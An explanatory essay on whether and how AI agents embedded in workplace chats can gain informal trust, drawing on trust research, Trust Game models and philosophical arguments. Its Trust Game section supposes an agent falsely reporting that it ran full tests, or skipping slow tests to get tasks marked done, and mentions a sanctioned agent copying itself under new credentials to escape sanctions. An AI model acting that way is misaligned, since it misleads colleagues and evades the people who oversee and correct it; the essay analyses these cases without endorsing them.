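# How AI agents could acquire trust inside human organizational networks

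## Informal trust at work and the AI agents now joining teams

Informal trust at work is trust in particular colleagues based on what people know about them, rather than on a contract or job title. It determines whose word people take without checking and whose requests they approve with little scrutiny. In 2026, software companies began selling AI agents that join a team's chats and documents much as a new colleague would. These agents are programs built on language models that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. People disagree about whether such agents will gain informal trust, and how.

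An engineer might find that a payment service is failing for some customers. She has a fix, but it touches risky code and a second person has to approve it. According to the organization chart, she should ask the manager who owns the service, but they have never met and the manager has a two-day backlog. Instead she writes to another colleague with approval rights, who worked through a bad outage with her last year. He reads the change, asks one question and approves it within ten minutes. If he had been on leave, he might have told her to try a friend of his in another office and mention his name.

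### The chart and the network

The engineer's firm has a formal structure, in which management assigns who reports to whom and who signs off on what. It also has an informal network of ties that people choose, which they use to ask for advice and favours and to pass on what they have heard. McEvily, Zaheer and Soda (2021), in *Network Trust*, note that order in such a network comes from shared expectations and the threat of exclusion, since nobody in it has the authority to settle disputes. Gossip, half-truths and real inside knowledge spread unevenly through the network, so two people in the same firm can hold opposite opinions of the same colleague, each based on what looks like good evidence.

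Trust can also pass through a third party, someone whose word or example affects the trust between two others. McEvily and colleagues give the case of Lisa, who chairs a university tenure committee and has to interpret a controversial letter from Bob, a scholar she does not know. She asks Don, who has written papers with Bob. Don puts her questions to Bob and reports back, and Lisa accepts what she hears because she trusts Don. Bob must also trust Don, who could mishandle what Bob confides. Trust passed on this way weakens with each additional intermediary.

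People at work may go to someone they know even when the firm has named somebody else for the job. Granovetter's (1985) *Economic Action and Social Structure* helps explain this. It asks why cheating is not widespread in everyday business. Economists had credited either contracts, deferred pay and managerial authority, which make cheating too costly, or a general morality that people absorb and follow more or less automatically. Granovetter objected that contracts and similar devices substitute for trust and give clever people a motive to find ways around them. General morality may explain why a traveller tips in a roadside restaurant far from home, but few dealings are that anonymous. Both explanations leave out the particular people involved and their history with each other. Granovetter used the term embeddedness for the dependence of economic and working behaviour on ongoing personal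 relations and the network around them.

Granovetter ranks the information people use to decide whom to trust. They rely on a general reputation for honesty when they have nothing better. Word from a trusted informant who has dealt with the person is worth more, and their own past dealings with the person are worth most, because these are easy to consult, detailed and known to be accurate. A continuing relation also gives the other side a reason to stay honest if they hope for future business, and working ties tend to pick up social obligations that go beyond self-interest. Granovetter gives the example of a fire. Strangers in a burning theatre each run for the door because they can't be sure the others will walk, while a family in a burning house does not trample its own members.

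The same relations also create opportunities for dishonesty. Embezzlers must first win enough trust to get access to the accounts, and confidence tricksters fake friendship, sometimes for a long time, to gain trust. Kickback schemes and bid rigging need a team whose members trust one another. Diamond merchants seal valuable deals with a handshake, in a community close enough for word of a cheat to spread fast, but the trade has also had a run of notorious insider thefts. Granovetter writes, "The more complete the trust, the greater the potential gain from malfeasance." He thought such betrayals were infrequent because of personal relations, but his argument is theoretical, supported by illustrations, and he did not measure how often trust is betrayed. He does establish that a close network can produce either honest dealing or fraud, and that predicting which requires looking at who is tied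 to whom.

### What it means to trust a colleague

The management paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the one who trusts, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The trustor decides whether to trust, and the trustee can honour or abuse that trust. When the colleague approves the engineer's change, he is a trustor, because his name is on the approval if the payment service goes down.

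Trust differs from prediction in that it involves vulnerability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody brings that boss any. Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition of trust to trustees whom the trustor perceives to "act and react with volition". This condition depends on how the trustee appears to the trustor, so it does not by itself exclude a machine that answers, remembers and volunteers help.

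Mayer and colleagues identify three grounds on which people judge whether a trustee is trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular field, so a team may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive, and it implies some attachment to that person, such as a mentor's to a protégé. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a brilliant and honest manager with no attachment to an employee may be the wrong person to tell about a mistake. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when people can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties get to know each other. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which matters most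 before they know anything about the trustee.

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, distinguished two kinds of trust and tested the distinction on 194 managers and professionals. Cognition-based trust rests on judged competence and reliability, as when people expect a colleague who has delivered before to deliver again. Affect-based trust rests on felt care and emotional ties. In McAllister's account, it grows out of frequent contact and help that goes beyond the job, which is evidence of concern because nobody required or paid for it. Some record of reliability usually has to come first, or the extra help looks like ingratiation. Once the emotional tie is strong, it can outlast the evidence that supported it, and people then excuse a friend's lapses.

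Cognition-based and affect-based trust are harder to separate in the data than in theory. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, cite a meta-analysis of trust in teams in which the two correlated at 0.76, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. They also argue that the usual questionnaires on affect-based trust mostly record beliefs about a relationship and little actual emotion. A survey score for "affective trust", in an agent or in anyone else, is therefore weaker evidence of an emotional bond than the label suggests. The distinction is still useful for asking what someone's trust rests on.

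Relational trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, based on dealings with them and with people who know them rather than on contract or rank. It is the kind of trust at issue when an agent joins a team. McEvily and colleagues limit the term to trust built through direct dealings, and call trust that comes through a go-between "secondhand trust." Trust differs from reliance, which is acting on the expectation that something will work, without expecting goodwill or commitment from it. For example, an engineer trusts the colleague who reads her code but relies on the server that compiles it.

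### AI agents with accounts of their own

An embedded agent is an AI agent with its own account and lasting memory that takes part in a team's shared spaces and can act unasked, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for one user's question. One of the fullest public descriptions is *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent called Team Agent inside a large technology company. Over five months, more than 20 teams had it in their group chats, documents and code repositories, where they could grant it the same access as a human colleague. Each team's copy kept its own memory. Team Agent filed bug reports based on what people said in chat, proposed moving heated exchanges out of the group and sometimes answered with an emoji. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate and not merely as a tool.

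Products of this kind are now on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), published in June, describes a version of its Claude model that joins the workplace chat service Slack "as a team member". The product was still in public beta in late August. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, and anyone there can give it work or take up a task where a colleague left off. Anthropic explains that in channels Claude works through service accounts set up by an administrator, so its posts and code changes appear under its own name, not the requester's. Its permissions are tied to the channel, and unless a user lends it personal access for a task, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." Informal trust works in almost the opposite way, because it depends heavily on who is asking.

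Anthropic states that Claude also keeps its notes by channel rather than by person, with some notes that it reads across the whole workspace and separate ones for private conversations. Anyone in a channel can read and change that channel's notes. In a shared channel, the agent therefore builds up knowledge of a team's conventions and decisions more than a history with each member, and colleagues can edit that knowledge, which they could not do with a person's memory.

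Since August, Claude has also had more freedom to speak first. A simple filter used to judge each message alone. Now the model reads the whole channel and either replies, starts a longer piece of work, adds the message to work already under way, or stays silent. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), one engineer posts a theory about a bug and another posts the evidence for it. Neither asks for anything, but Claude connects the two messages, opens an investigation and brings both people in. Any member of the channel can switch such interventions off.

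Some of the work resembles the engineer's problem. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* lists bug fixing and chasing approvals among common uses. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes a channel where Claude is the first to check all marketing text that needs legal review. It lists problems, settles what it can with the person who asked, and calls in a lawyer for the points that need sign-off. Review used to take a day or longer and now takes about 30 minutes. This is a vendor's account of its own staff, but it shows an agent in the role of the engineer's helpful colleague, helping a person in a hurry get an approval.

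SpaceXAI has taken a different approach. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes bots, in beta since August, that share a cloud computer, sign in to a user's work tools and follow up on threads the user has dropped. One heading on the launch page is "Trust your Bots with more over time". The page also quotes SpaceXAI employees, including a salesman who showed a bot a routine once and now trusts it "to run forever" without review. In the terms above, he is describing reliance, because he expects the routine to keep working and mentions no goodwill behind it.

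Slack sells Slackbot as an "AI teammate for the whole team", and Salesforce's *Meet the new Slack* promotes it as a teammate "whose status is always green", referring to the green dot that shows a colleague is online. Slackbot is a borderline case of an embedded agent because, according to Salesforce, it learns a user's preferences and offers help without being asked, but Slack promises that a human will approve every action it takes.

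Microsoft has gone furthest in giving agents the outward signs of employment. *Agent 365 Identity*, its documentation for a preview product, describes agents that have a directory entry, a mailbox and a place on the organization chart. Colleagues can mention them by name in chats and documents. The directory marks them as agents, and they have no passwords. It is no longer rare for agents to appear on such charts. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human-resources and finance managers, and 23% reported that their organization puts AI agents on organizational or workflow charts.

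### Four views of how agents might gain trust

An account and a box on the org chart put an agent in the formal structure, but not in the informal network that the engineer used. Whether it joins that network matters for oversight, meaning people's ability to check an agent's work and to correct, limit or remove the agent. People tend to watch a trusted colleague less closely, as McAllister predicted for human peers.

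Sceptics argue that people can only rely on agents, not have relational trust in them, because agents have nothing at stake. Others expect agents to earn trust as new employees do, by doing small jobs well until colleagues give them larger ones. A third group expects employers and respected colleagues to confer trust on an agent by giving it a role or vouching for it. A fourth view is that an agent, or whoever controls it, can manufacture trust through familiarity, warmth and apparent endorsement, which people take as signs of a trustworthy colleague.

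## How past dealings and future sanctions sustain trust

Whether AI agents can gain trust at work depends partly on what sustains trust between people, who could often profit by letting each other down. Sociologists and economists study this with the Trust Game, a model of a single decision to trust. The game helps explain why strangers find it hard to trust each other and how repeated dealings and word of mouth can make trust easier.

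### A single encounter

The game has two players and at most two moves. In the case of the payment service, the colleague with approval rights is the trustor and the engineer, who promises to test her fix thoroughly before it goes live, is the trustee. He moves first, and either approves the change because of that promise or declines. If he declines, the game ends and each of them gets a modest payoff, P. If he approves, she can honour his trust by running the tests, which gives each of them a better payoff, R. If she abuses his trust by skipping them, she gets T, which is higher than R because she saves an evening's work, and he gets S, which is lower than P because he is on record as approving a change that may fail.

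Say that P is 1, R is 3, T is 5 and S is 0. The colleague can predict the outcome by starting from the last move. Once he has approved, the engineer gets 5 for skipping the tests and 3 for running them, so if she cares only about her own payoff, she will skip them. Her promise doesn't change this, because nobody can enforce it. Approving would leave him with 0, so he declines and takes 1. Each player makes the best choice available, yet both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust* (Raub, Frey and Buskens, 2014) describes this as a social dilemma.

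The game is about the engineer's incentives, not her skill. The threat of refusing her next request may stop her from skipping tests, but it can't improve her ability to test. Raub and Buskens (2008), in *Theory and Empirical Research in Analytical Sociology*, note that some researchers use a separate word, "confidence", for the problem of doubtful competence.

### Repeated dealings

Colleagues usually meet again. Raub and colleagues model this as a repeated game in which another round follows each one with a fixed probability w, so the players never know which round will be the last. When w is 0.5, they can expect one more round after the current one, and when w is 0.9 they can expect nine.

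The colleague can now make his trust depend on how she behaves. The harshest way to do so is a trigger strategy, in which he approves her changes until he learns that she has skipped the tests, and then never approves another. If she always honours his trust, she gets R in every round. If she abuses it, she gets T once and P from then on. Abuse therefore gains her T − R today and costs her R − P in each later round. Honouring trust is worth her while if the expected losses are at least as large as the gain, which works out as

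w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. Skipping the tests gains her 2 now but loses her 2 in every later round, so running them is worthwhile only if she expects at least one later round. At w = 0.4 she expects only two-thirds of a round, so her expected loss is about 1.3 and she is better off skipping the tests. He can work this out too, so he declines from the start.

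Meeting the threshold makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. However high w is, two colleagues can get stuck in distrust, where he never approves anything and she would skip the tests if he did. The threshold also assumes the harshest punishment. If he forgives her after a while, she has less to lose by skipping the tests, so w must be higher to keep her honest.

### Two trustors who compare notes

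Now add the colleague's friend in another office, who can also approve changes. In each round, the engineer takes one change to the colleague and then another to the friend. If the two never talk, each can punish only what she does to him, and the threshold stays at 0.5. But suppose each learns at once how she treated the other, and both refuse her after a single abuse. Raub and colleagues show that trust is then possible when

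w ≥ (T − R) / ((T − P) + (R − P))

The bottom of the fraction grows by R − P, which is what she loses in each later round when a second person stops trusting her. The top stays the same because she still gains from only one abuse. In the example, the threshold falls to 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.33. At w = 0.4, she still gains 2 by skipping the tests, but she now loses 4 in every later round, for an expected total of about 2.7. She therefore runs the tests, and both of them can safely approve her changes. Without the exchange of news, the three could not have trusted one another at that w.

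The network helps only if news of cheating travels fast. If the engineer were to cheat, she would do best to cheat the friend, who comes second in the round, because if she cheated the colleague first, the friend would hear in time to refuse her in the same round. If she could cheat both before either heard, she would double her gain along with her later losses, and the threshold would return to 0.5. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, derive a similar result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a related game in which either player can cheat the other. In their model, the network helps only if people hear that someone has cheated before they next deal with that person. The advantage disappears if everyone meets everyone else in every round.

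In the example, sharing news makes a difference only when w is at least 0.33 but below 0.5. When w is higher, each pair can sustain trust without shared news, and when it is lower, trust fails even with it. Within that range the engineer benefits too, because nobody would approve her changes if news weren't shared. Raub and colleagues point out that a trustee may therefore be willing to pay for a channel that lets others share news about her, because it makes her promises believable. At w = 0.4, such a channel could be worth up to about 6.7 points to her.

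### Learning and control

In these models everyone knows the payoffs from the start, so the colleague has nothing to learn about the engineer. He trusts her because cheating would not be in her interest. In practice, he would probably say he trusts her because of how she behaved in last year's outage. *Embedded trust* (Buskens and Raub, 2002) calls these two mechanisms control and learning. Control is trust based on the power of the trustor or third parties to punish abuse later. Learning is trust based on what the trustor knows of the trustee's past conduct, either from experience or from others. Each can work within the pair or through the network, which gives four combinations.

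| | Within the pair | Through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | He remembers how she behaved in the outage. | His friend tells him how she has treated others. |
| Control | He can refuse her next request. | He can warn his friend, who may refuse her too. |

Buskens and Raub argue that researchers should study learning and control together, partly because the same good behaviour can come from either conscience or fear of losing trust. Suppose some engineers would always run the tests, while others would skip them whenever doing so benefited them. The colleague can't tell which kind of engineer he is dealing with. In a single encounter, he should approve if the chance that she is conscientious exceeds (P − S) / (R − S), which is one-third in the example.

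The problem changes if they will work together for a known number of rounds. If he were sure that she had no conscience, he would never trust her. She would cheat in the last round, so he would refuse to trust her then. She would therefore have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, so he would refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But if he is unsure, an engineer without a conscience has a reason to act as if she had one, because skipping a single test would reveal that she doesn't. In the solution that Raub and Buskens describe, she never cheats in the early rounds. Toward the end, she may cheat and he may refuse to trust her, and after the first abuse or refusal he no longer trusts her.

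He learns nothing from her good conduct in those early rounds, because both sorts of engineer would have behaved the same way. A clean record is better evidence of character if the person could have cheated without losing much.

### How people behave in experiments

There is strong evidence that people learn how much to trust a partner from their own dealings with that partner. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies in which more than 8,000 people repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to the same partners, or how much. The share that a partner gave back had by far the largest effect on how people's trust changed between the first round and the last. Information from the experimenters beforehand about a partner's morals or trustworthiness could also make a difference. Whether the partner belonged to their own social group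 did not affect how much people learned.

People also learn from third parties, sometimes without knowing how those parties' dealings turned out. In *Third-Party Effects*, Barrera and Buskens (2009) formed groups of four investors and two recipients, and each investor sent money to one of the recipients over 15 rounds. Some investors could see both what another investor had sent and what had come back, while others saw only what had been sent. Investors learned most from their own dealings, but they also copied what others sent without knowing what had come back, and this imitation seemed especially important among the effects of third-party information. Copying can be sensible, since a person who keeps getting cheated will probably stop sending money. But if everyone copies, a whole group's trust may depend on very few people's experience.

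Third-party information also raises trust and trustworthiness when the trustee knows the trustor has it, according to *The Impact of Third-Party Information on Trust*. It is less clear how people weigh good reports against bad ones, or a friend's gossip against a stranger's direct experience.

Network control has been harder to isolate. Buskens, Raub and van der Veer (2010), in *Trust in triads*, designed an experiment to separate it from the other mechanisms. Their 72 participants, mostly students, played in groups of two trustors and one trustee for 15 rounds. If a trustor declined to trust the trustee, each earned 10 points. If the trustor placed trust and the trustee honoured it, each earned 20, but if the trustee abused it, the trustee earned 40 and the trustor nothing. In half of the sessions, both trustors saw every move in each other's games, while in the other half they saw only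 the moves in their own.

Trustees responded to the threat of exposure by honouring trust more often when the two trustors shared information. Trustors trusted more after they saw the trustee treat the other trustor well and less after they saw an abuse. They also trusted more when many rounds remained, which suggests that they understood their own power to punish. But they did not trust more because the other trustor could punish the trustee too.

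Raub and Buskens suggest that trustors would have had to think too many steps ahead. A trustee only needs to realize that if she cheats one trustor, the other will hear of it. A trustor has to realize that the trustee is thinking this, and that the other trustor would act on the news. There is a little evidence for this explanation. In *Embedded Trust*, their slides on the experiment, Buskens, Raub and van der Veer (2008) report some support for the idea that trustors who had already played the trustee's part responded more to the other trustor's power to punish.

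Raub and Buskens describe a similar pattern in a survey of 788 small and medium-sized Dutch firms, covering 1,252 real purchases of computer hardware and software. Suppliers performed better when the buyer had more ties to their other customers. But buyers with such ties put about as much effort into negotiating and drafting contracts as the rest, and the researchers treated that effort as a sign of distrust. In a separate study of hypothetical deals, 40 purchasing managers did plan less of this work when they knew the supplier's other customers. The managers may have learned from experience how suppliers think, or simply expected those customers to have useful information.

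Other experiments differ on how much the network matters. Corten and colleagues had 156 people play in groups of six. Their model predicted that, with the payoffs used, shared information would lower the threshold from 0.71 to 0.5, but people who could see everyone's games cooperated no more than those who saw only their own. *Trust in triads* (Van Miltenburg, Buskens and Raub, 2012) reports an extended replication of the earlier triads experiment, designed to study the effects of experience. *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness* (Frey, Buskens and Corten) lists that replication among a few studies that found no effect of shared information on trust or cooperation.

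In a 2019 experiment by Frey and colleagues with 342 participants, trustees who could gain by cheating were between 19 and 40 percentage points more likely to honour trust when the experimenters had the two trustors share information. Trustors were 22 points more likely to place trust when they shared information, except where 40% of trustees had no reason to cheat. In that case, sharing made almost no difference to trustors. The analysis left out trustors who had already seen an abuse, but those who shared information had still seen more honest behaviour than those who did not, so learning may account for part of the effect.

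In some of the games, trustees could pay to set up the information channel themselves, which the theory predicts they should sometimes do. Trustees who could gain by cheating paid for it nearly as often overall (25%) as those who could not (29%), so paying for the channel was weak evidence of honesty.

To resolve the conflicting results, Volker, Buskens and Raub (2025), in *Network Control Effects on Trust*, reanalysed the data from all the suitable experiments they could find. They used Bayesian Evidence Synthesis, which combines the support for a hypothesis across studies with different designs. Volker and Klugkist (2023) had tested the method in simulations in *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*. Together, the experiments strongly support network control, most clearly where people shared a network but did not deal with the same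 partner repeatedly. The support is weaker and less consistent where they did both, as most members of a team do. The finding may therefore apply better to the engineer's first request to the friend in another office than to her dealings with people she works with every week.

The synthesis covers cooperation as well as trust, so it does not overturn the finding that trustors in the triads experiment ignored third-party sanctions. On balance, the threat of exposure seems to keep trustees honest more than it reassures trustors. If people decide mainly on what they have seen and heard, they may not notice when that threat is missing.

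### Applying the model to an AI trustee

The two thresholds depend on strong assumptions. Raub and colleagues assume that all information is correct, everyone knows the payoffs, the players are fully rational and the game has no fixed end. They report similar results from a more complex model with a fixed end and uncertainty about the trustee's motives, so the assumption of no fixed end matters less than it might seem. They are less comfortable that trust in the simple model depends only on the trustee's temptation. In experiments, people also trust less when they themselves have more to lose.

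The assumption of correct information is harder to defend in an office, where gossip among managers can be mistaken or self-serving. Raub and Buskens add that warning others takes effort, while the benefit goes to everyone, so people may not bother. Raub and Buskens expect network effects to weaken as these problems worsen.

The model also relies on the assumptions that the trustee is the same individual from one round to the next and that losing people's trust makes her worse off. Both are so obvious for human colleagues that they seldom need stating. For an embedded agent, each of the four cells raises a question.

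Learning within the pair depends on whether an agent's past conduct towards someone indicates how it will act after an update to its model or an edit to its notes. Learning through the network depends on whether the agent a colleague vouches for will have the same model, instructions and permissions when the listener deals with it. Control within the pair depends on whether an agent loses anything that would affect its behaviour when one person stops giving it work. Control through the network depends on who suffers the consequences when word of an abuse spreads, and whether people hear of it before the agent has done the same thing to many others.

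## The view that agents have nothing at stake and so cannot be trusted as colleagues

Sceptics accept that an AI agent can be useful and dependable, but they deny that it can be trusted, because nothing that happens to it as a result of its actions matters to it. They warn that colleagues who treat their dependence on an agent as trust will expect things from it that it cannot give.

### Betrayal and disappointment

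The philosophical case starts from a distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) argues that people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill towards them. They can rely on someone's habits, fear or greed even if that person is indifferent to them or dislikes them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or let them down.

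Trust and reliance often occur together. Baier imagines customers who must keep buying from a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him take precautions. They can also trust him, if they believe he does not want them to be harmed.

Goodwill matters because people who are trusted have to use their judgement. In Baier's account, people who trust someone leave something they value in that person's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds that discretion, even with kind intentions. The colleague who approves the engineer's fix to the payment service leaves his reputation in her care, and no instructions could list everything she should do to protect it.

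Many philosophers agree that trust is more than reliance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. They disagree about what else it requires, so *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the trustee will do as expected, whatever the motive. On the affective account, the trustee must act from goodwill and respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. On the normative account, the trustee must be committed to doing what they ought to do, and others must be able to properly blame them for failing.

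Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, judge it competent and be vulnerable to it. That satisfies the rational account of trust, but Ryan argues that this account describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the fear lasts, but it would be odd to say they trust him. Ryan thinks AI fails the other two accounts because it cannot care how its decisions turn out or bear responsibility for them. The people who develop and use AI remain responsible, and Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy AI lets them escape that responsibility.

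Ryan was writing about narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks. Today's agents can do far more, but wider abilities do not by themselves give them feelings or responsibility. Someone who thinks an AI system might have feelings could still reject the premise.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person, which makes it fitting to feel betrayed by them or grateful to them. Neither feeling is fitting towards an alarm clock. They take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but they ask developers to be consistent. A developer whose safety case depends on a system being only a tool should show that it is reliable rather than appeal to its honesty. By the same reasoning, a firm should not introduce an agent as a teammate and then answer complaints by saying that it is only software.

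They also point out that AI systems have no settled social role, and people's roles determine what others may expect of them. A lawyer who stays silent in court about facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest, though the same silence might be dishonest outside that role. A colleague who asks an embedded agent whether a change is safe may not know whether it is answering as the requester's helper or as the team's reviewer.

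### What an agent could lose

The sociological case depends less on what an agent is like inside. People keep their word partly because, if they break it, they may feel ashamed, get a bad name and find that colleagues stop answering their messages. Qadri and colleagues observe that accountability in a team presumes that its members care about such things, and that agents do not share that psychology. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that people's values are connected to their own existence and to the consequences of their actions, whereas developers and operators set an agent's goals or the conditions under which it learns them.

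Kun (2025) says in *Can AI be Accountable?* that for someone to be accountable, the people they answer to must be able to ask for information about their actions, discuss it and impose a sanction. Kun judges that too much of today's AI allows none of this. An embedded agent allows more, since anyone in the channel can ask it why it made a change and argue with the answer, but it is harder to see what would count as a sanction.

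A team can stop giving an agent work, cut its permissions or remove it from the channel. A human colleague treated in any of these ways would lose standing. The agent has no standing of its own, because an administrator gave it its place and can restore that place by changing a setting. Removing the agent protects the team from further harm but does not deter the first abuse.

Human accountability also depends on people being unable to easily shed their names and histories. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls this "identity friction" and argues that agents lack it. A sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a company's owners can start a new company to avoid the old one's liabilities. Inside a firm, where administrators issue the accounts, the agent could not easily do this alone. But an administrator could produce the same effect by replacing the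 agent with a renamed copy, even without meaning to hide anything.

### Whose payoffs are at stake

In the Trust Game, control works only if the trustee's behaviour responds to payoffs. Suppose an agent writes the fix for the payment service and reports that it ran the full tests, and the colleague approves the change because of that report. The payoffs T, R and P could belong to the agent, to the company that makes it or to the manager who deployed it.

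| Trustee | T: abuses trust | R: honours trust | P: gets no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Task marked as done, tests skipped | Task done, tests run | No task |
| Maker | Sales, with money saved on reliability | Sales, after paying for reliability | No sales to this customer |
| Manager | Quick results with little set-up or review | Results after careful set-up and review | Colleagues refuse to work with the agent |

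If none of these outcomes affects how the agent behaves, then T, R and P are in effect equal for it. The colleague cannot deter the agent by threatening to refuse its next request, but the agent also gains nothing by skipping the tests, whereas the engineer was tempted to skip them because testing would take up her evening. This weakens the sceptics' case, because an agent trained to run the tests might run them whether or not anyone could punish it.

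An agent that pursues goals can still be tempted to cut corners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, considers the objection that penalties cannot work on something without desires, fear or pain. It replies that agents are goal-oriented, in the sense that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes, whether or not they feel anything. A penalty that interferes with those outcomes might therefore change their behaviour. But an agent that pursues the goal of getting tasks marked as done may also skip a slow test.

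The penalty works only if the agent's goals extend beyond the current task. In the engineer's case, the probability of another round, w, had to be at least 0.5. Even if the team expects to work with the agent for years, w is in effect 0 if the agent's behaviour is directed only at the current task, because later rounds have no influence on it.

One remedy would be to give agents something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that agents with property could be deterred as people and corporations are, and that the law could require them to have capital or insurance to cover damage. It also describes sanctions as feedback from which an agent learns not to repeat an error. Such feedback can improve an agent's later conduct even if the agent never anticipates being sanctioned, but it doesn't protect the first person harmed.

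An agent's maker already has a lot to lose, since it hopes to keep its customers for years. Ryan cites manufacturers of self-driving cars, who have acknowledged responsibility for their vehicles and adopted strong quality checks during testing. But an agent's failures at work may be much less obvious than a car crash, which is hard to hide and which investigators can often trace to a fault.

The earlier threshold assumed that abuse always comes to light. Suppose instead that customers notice it and trace it to the maker with probability d, and that an abuse they miss at the time never comes out. The maker still gains T − R immediately, but it now has only a chance d of losing R − P in each later round. Because it can expect w / (1 − w) later rounds, honouring trust is worthwhile if

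d ≥ (T − R)(1 − w) / ((R − P)w)

With the engineer's payoffs and w at 0.9, cutting a corner gains the maker 2 points and puts 2 at risk in each of nine later rounds, or 18 in all. The maker therefore has reason to be careful if customers catch at least one abuse in nine. If they catch only one in 20, the expected loss is 0.9 points, less than the 2 gained by cutting the corner. Customers have even less control over small failures, which they may not punish at all, because few would cancel a contract over one skipped test or a slightly misleading summary.

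Having many customers does not automatically solve the problem, because a maker that cuts a corner in a model can pass the fault to all of them before any hears of it. Its immediate gain therefore grows along with its later losses. More customers do make it more likely that someone will notice. If 50 customers each have an independent one-in-20 chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. This helps most with faults that look the same everywhere. A failure that depends on one team's notes and permissions may happen only once, and the team may put it down to bad luck.

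The manager is the only one of the three who belongs to the informal network. Colleagues remember who brought in a careless agent, and the manager may need their help later. But the manager can promise only what they control, such as the agent's permissions and how closely someone reviews its work. If the agent skips the tests despite careful setup, the manager has not abused anyone's trust, and the threat of punishment would not have prevented the failure. The maker and the manager may also blame each other, which makes it harder to hold either responsible.

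The sociological and philosophical arguments are in some tension. The sociological one is that an agent is hard to trust because sanctions do not affect it. But for Baier, we do not need to trust someone who behaves well only because of sanctions, so relying on a maker's fear of losing sales is like relying on the shopkeeper's wish for profit. Sceptics can still use both arguments, because human colleagues usually offer a mixture of goodwill and concern for their reputation. They argue that an agent offers neither. Giving agents property would therefore answer the objection about sanctions but not the one about goodwill.

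### Replies to the sceptics

In *What is it like to trust a rock?*, Lewis and Marsh (2022) take a functionalist view of trust, which concerns how people decide whether to trust others, including machines. They treat trust as a rule of thumb and suggest that much of the debate misses the point because people are "doing their own thing anyway". Marsh develops the idea in *The Elephant in the Room*, a book chapter that describes trust as accepting that things may go wrong in someone else's hands. The trustee need not know about this trust. For example, people trust governments that do not know them as individuals, and Marsh trusts his service dog.

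If trust means accepting that risk, people can trust an agent, and their trust is warranted when the agent behaves well enough. This rebuts the claim that trust in agents is always unwarranted, but only by counting as trust what Baier and Ryan call reliance. Sceptics could agree that it is reasonable to depend on an agent with a good record, but they would still deny that it has the goodwill people count on when a colleague must use discretion and nobody is checking.

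The chapter also predicts that people will trust machines whether or not they should. It cites experiments from the 1990s by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, in which people rated a computer's work more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. They behaved as if they wanted to spare its feelings, though they knew it was a machine. These findings suggest that people will trust agents, but they do not show that the trust is warranted. Marsh's chapter notes that people can choose to trust something untrustworthy.

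In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Pepijn Al also argues against speaking of trust in AI, but identifies objections that critics like Ryan must answer. One is that some people do experience trust in AI, but this again shows only that people give trust. A more serious objection is that people trust institutions, which have no feelings either.

Ryan replies that people who use eBay trust the company, or the individuals in it, to protect them from fraud, and merely rely on its website and algorithms. But if people can trust the company itself, then something without feelings can be trusted. The example is weaker against the argument about stakes, because a company has money and a reputation to lose, and staff who can feel ashamed. It does suggest that agents lack a stake because of how people set them up, which people could change.

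Another reply is that artefacts have obligations set by their functions and are trustworthy if they are disposed to meet them. If that is right, people could be justified in trusting an agent that has neither feelings nor a stake. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are not convinced that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that trustworthiness requires.

People may also trust an agent without considering what it has to lose, much as trustors in the triads experiment showed no sign of counting on each other's power to punish. That would not justify their trust, and it gives sceptics another reason for concern.

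### Unequal obligations

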